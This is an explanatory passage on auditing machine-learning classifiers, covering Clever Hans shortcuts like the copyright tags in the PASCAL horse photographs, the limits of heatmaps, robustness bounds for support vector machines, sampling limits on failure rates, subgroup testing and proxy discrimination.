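The linear support vector machine's input was a *Fisher vector*, a list of about 330,000 numbers that summarises how small patches of a photograph compare with 256 typical patterns. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 images used to compare methods of recognising 20 kinds of object. The horse test measures how well a method ranks photographs with horses above those without. The support vector machine scored 80.45% and a neural network scored 81.60%, so by this measure they were about equally good at recognising horses.

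Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) used relevance propagation in *Analyzing Classifiers* to divide each photograph's score among its pixels, and displayed the result as a heatmap. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse, while the support vector machine's highlighted the bottom left corner, where the researchers found a photographer's copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that about a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and that nobody had noticed the tags for almost a decade. The test score could not reveal the problem because the test photographs had the same tags.

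When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the support vector machine no longer classified it as a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the support vector machine classified it as a horse. They edited only a few photographs, so the test shows that the tag can change the classification but not how often it does. The tag can't explain the whole score, since most horse photographs lack it. The classifier also relied on hurdles and other show-jumping scenery.

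Inspecting heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had a computer group similar ones. The heatmaps for horses fell into four groups, which highlighted a horse with a rider, hurdles, a tag in a portrait photograph, and a tag in a landscape photograph. The grouping also showed that the neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the artificial padding at the edges of the images. The researchers had missed this when they examined heatmaps by hand.

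### A heatmap is only a lead

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether heatmaps show what a model has learned. They trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. One version had a watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. The networks trained on the first version learned to use the watermark. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where it was equally common on cats and dogs.

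But the heatmaps highlighted the watermark for all the networks, including those that had never seen one in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmap marked that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue to the class during training explained at most 3%. Clark and colleagues therefore want researchers to re-examine earlier successes, including the horse case. In that case, however, the neural network's heatmap did not highlight the tag, so visibility alone is unlikely to explain the result. Removing the tag also changed the support vector machine's answer. An auditor can use a heatmap to choose which feature to edit, but needs the edit to show that the classifier depends on that feature.

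### Silent recordings and missing lungs

An auditor can also remove everything that ought to matter and see whether the classifier still works. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to neural networks that detect five conditions in chest X-rays. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs blacked out than on images that showed only the lungs. Even when a whole rectangle around the lungs was blacked out in both training and testing, the networks had an AUC of at least 0.74 for every condition. Some of the remaining evidence may be legitimate, since fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. Networks that detect glaucoma in eye photographs did little better than chance without the optic disc, as they should.

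Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, kept only the silent parts of recordings from five collections of clinical speech. In a collection of people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder, a classifier using one set of features scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on the full recordings, where 1 is perfect. The classifier was probably responding to differences in microphones or rooms. In one of the two Parkinson's collections, however, silence from the original recordings scored 0.46 to 0.59, well below the 0.74 to 0.87 for full recordings, so Jouaiti and Ma overstate their results when they describe a pattern across all five collections.

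A misleading clue can raise the test score. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes an experiment that added coughs to every recording labelled "happy". The AUC for recognising happy speech rose from 0.761 to 0.943, so anyone choosing between the two classifiers by test score would have picked the one that relied on coughs.

### Exact answers for a linear classifier

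All these tests try out particular cases. With a linear classifier, an auditor who has the weights can also calculate what would happen to cases that nobody has tried. The score changes fastest in the direction of the weight vector w, by ‖w‖ for each unit of distance, so the distance from a case x to the boundary is exactly

|f(x)| / ‖w‖

In the two-message example, the message at (4, 1) scores 0.5 and ‖w‖ is 0.71, so the message is 0.71 from the boundary. By the same reasoning, moving a case by at most ρ in any direction changes its score by at most ρ‖w‖. *Gap Safe Screening Rules for Fast Training of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2026) describes a training method that adds ρ‖w‖ when calculating each example's shortfall, as if the example had moved by ρ in the worst direction.

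If instead every feature can change by up to ε, the largest possible change in the score is

ε × (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a classifier has 10,000 weights, each 0.01 or −0.01, and every feature has a standard deviation of 1. Changing every feature by 0.02 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, enough to take a case from +1 to −1. Each feature has changed by only a fiftieth of its standard deviation, so a person comparing the two cases might see no difference.

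An auditor who only sampled random changes would not discover that moving every feature by 0.02 can reverse the class. When each feature moves up or down by that amount at random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by only 0.02. Reversing the class would take a score change 50 times larger, which would not happen in any feasible number of trials. An auditor who has the formula can calculate the worst case immediately.

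### What an auditor can guarantee with a kernel

With a Gaussian kernel, the boundary is flat only in the feature space, and there the distance is still |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A computer can find ‖w‖ from the kernel values between support vectors. Moving a case by a distance r in the input space moves it by at most r/σ in the feature space. The case therefore keeps its class under any change smaller than

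σ|f(x)| / ‖w‖

This guarantee holds for every Gaussian classifier, but it can be far too cautious. The Gaussian version of the two-message classifier has σ = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1.43. Its boundary happens to be a straight line, so we can compare the guarantee with the true distance:

| Message | Score | Guaranteed distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1 | 0.70 | 1.41 |
| (4, 1) | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
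| (10, 10) | below 10⁻²¹ | practically 0 | 11.3 |

As the last row shows, an auditor should not treat a Gaussian score as a distance.

Ranzato and Zanella (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, prove more by calculating the range of scores around a given case. Their worked example has two features, four support vectors and a kernel that squares the dot product. The case is at (5, 1), and each feature may change by up to 1. A simple method calculates the range of each support vector's term separately and adds the ranges, giving a score between −9.2 and 12.7. This range is too wide to settle the class, because the sum allows the first feature to be 4 in one term and 6 in another.

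Their better method writes the features as 5 + e₁ and 1 + e₂ and keeps track of e₁ and e₂ throughout the calculation, so that opposite effects can cancel. It gives a score range of 0.20 to 3.07, which is entirely positive, so no allowed change can reverse the class. If the range had included zero, the auditor could not have told whether a reversal was possible, because the true range might still have been entirely positive.

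Ranzato and Zanella report that their program proved this kind of stability for a much larger share of test images than a similar program did for neural networks. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identified no other method for proving such stability in support vector machines, but *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (2023) has since presented one.

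An auditor can also search for a small change that reverses the class. If the search succeeds, the boundary is at most that far away. If it fails, a better search might still succeed, because the score of a kernel classifier can have many peaks and valleys where a search gets stuck. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used such searches to compare kernel classifiers with neural networks. As the allowed changes grew, the kernel classifiers lost accuracy more slowly than networks with ordinary training, and the gap sometimes reached 40 percentage points. They note that an earlier study found that support vector machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, and that their own Gaussian classifiers needed proper tuning. An auditor therefore can't assume that a classifier is robust because of its type.

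### What 3,000 successful tests show

Error rates depend on which cases arrive and what their true classes are, so an auditor can only estimate them from a sample. Suppose an auditor tests 3,000 randomly chosen cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

If a classifier passes about 3,000 randomly sampled tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. This holds for any number of features, which makes sampling attractive for classifiers whose boundaries nobody can picture. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion as the acceptable failure rate shrinks, and showing with the same confidence that fewer than one case in a million fails takes about three million tests without a failure.

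The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, so a test set made up of a fifth of them has three. Thousands of recordings of those three would provide little evidence of how the classifier handles other speakers.

Like the earlier bound on a surrogate's fidelity, this limit covers only cases from the same source as the sample. Tests on 3,000 more photographs from the PASCAL collection would have included the same copyright tags, and would not have shown how the classifier labels a horse photographed by someone else. The limit also does not apply when a spammer deliberately looks for the rare messages that get through.

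### A million subgroups

A classifier can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often for a small group. If an auditor records 20 yes-or-no attributes of each person, such as whether they are over 60 or live in a city, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible subgroups. A test set of 100,000 people leaves at least 90% of them empty. Testing 3,000 people in each subgroup would require over three billion in total.

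An auditor can still check every group defined by one or two attributes. The 190 pairs of attributes, with four combinations each, make 760 two-attribute groups. Even if the classifier treats them all equally, a test with a 5% false alarm rate will flag about 38 of them by chance, so the auditor has to retest the flagged groups on new cases.

For a linear classifier, an auditor can answer some questions about all the subgroups exactly. The sum of the positive weights on the 20 attributes is the most that any combination can raise a score, and the sum of the negative weights is the most that any can lower it. The auditor can calculate these limits, which hold for all 1,048,576 combinations, without testing anyone, but they don't show how often the classifier is wrong about people in those subgroups.

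### Comparing error rates between groups

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, give an example of what a group comparison can reveal. They used a neural network to turn chest X-rays into embeddings and trained a classifier on these to detect COVID-19. Its accuracy, averaged over people with and without the disease, was 88.6%. The images came from an older hospital collection without COVID-19 cases and a newer mixed collection.

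The classifier was right about every image from the hospital collection, but in the mixed collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the people who did not have COVID-19, which rules out practical use. The overall average hid these errors because the hospital images were easy, and Kauffmann and colleagues point out that someone who did not know where the images came from could easily have missed them.

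Auditors should compare false positives and false negatives separately across groups, since a group can have an ordinary total error rate but an unusual share of one kind of error. This requires the true answers, which may not exist. A bank, for example, doesn't know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Changing one attribute

In a paired test, an auditor runs the classifier on a case, changes one attribute, and runs it again. The auditor doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test only involves comparing the two outputs. For example, an auditor might add a copyright tag to a photograph of a car. Kauffmann and colleagues did something similar with a linear classifier that used a neural network's embeddings to distinguish eight kinds of truck. When they added a logo to every image, the classifier's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

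If the attribute is an input to a linear classifier, the auditor can measure its effect with one pair of cases that differ only in that attribute. Changing the attribute shifts the score by its weight times the size of the change, whatever the other features are. With a nonlinear kernel, the shift also depends on the other features, so the auditor has to test many pairs and can still miss a combination of features for which the attribute has a large effect.

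### Discrimination through other features

If a linear classifier gives a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, a weight of zero, changing only that attribute never changes a decision. The classifier will therefore pass every paired test on that attribute, but it can still disadvantage one group. Suppose a lender's classifier gives every applicant a score of 0.5, subtracts 1 for living in the north of a city, and refuses anyone who scores below zero. If 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north, the lender refuses those same percentages of each group.

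A small weight on a word can mislead in the same way. Burrell's spam filter caught a Nigerian scam despite its tiny weight on "Nigeria". A large weight can also be misread. A lender's classifier could give a protected attribute a large weight because the attribute, like a suppressor, corrects for a bias in another feature, and deleting it might make the outcomes less equal.

The lender could drop the address, but with many features there may be no obvious one to remove. Suppose the two groups differ as the two classes did in the earlier example with 1,000 weak features. Each feature has a correlation of only 0.05 with group membership, so an auditor looking for suspicious features would probably accept them all, yet their sum identifies a person's group correctly 94.3% of the time. A classifier that adds up these features to predict something else will give the two groups very different scores,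 even if no weight looks unusual.

Medical images can also contain such information. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites studies that recovered demographic attributes from the embeddings of X-rays and other scans, and one in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels.

An auditor can test whether the features reveal group membership by training a second classifier to predict the group from those features. Even if the second classifier succeeds, the original may not use that information. Comparing the original's scores and decisions between the groups shows whether its results differ. Both checks require the auditor to know which group people belong to, so a lender that never records ethnicity makes its classifier harder to audit. A difference in outcomes doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, because the groups may differ in ways that the law allows a lender to consider.

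### What each kind of access adds

An auditor who sees only the outputs can estimate error rates, run paired tests and search for changes that reverse a decision. If the classifier is linear and returns scores, the auditor can also work out all its parameters. The spam filter returns the constant b for an empty message, and b plus a word's weight for a message containing only that word once. Recovering the 1,899 weights and the constant therefore takes 1,900 queries. It takes more if the filter returns only "spam" or "ordinary", and no similarly simple method works for a Gaussian kernel.

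If the owner provides the parameters, the auditor doesn't have to rely on sampling to find the worst effect of a small change to an input. The auditor can calculate that effect exactly for a linear classifier, and can at least try to prove that particular decisions are stable for a kernel classifier. Measuring error rates still requires a labelled sample, because the parameters don't include the true answers for new cases.

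Training data can help explain where a fault came from. Someone who sorted the PASCAL photographs by class and looked at the corners could have found the copyright tags without running any classifier, but would still have needed to test a particular classifier to show that it used them. Records of where each case came from are especially useful, as the two sources of X-rays show. Kauffmann and colleagues also traced the fault without those records. They used an attribution method, which needed access to the inside of the neural network, and found that the network treated two COVID-positive images as similar because of text printed on both.

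All these methods work best when the classifier's owner cooperates. Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer can hide a classifier's behaviour from such inspection.
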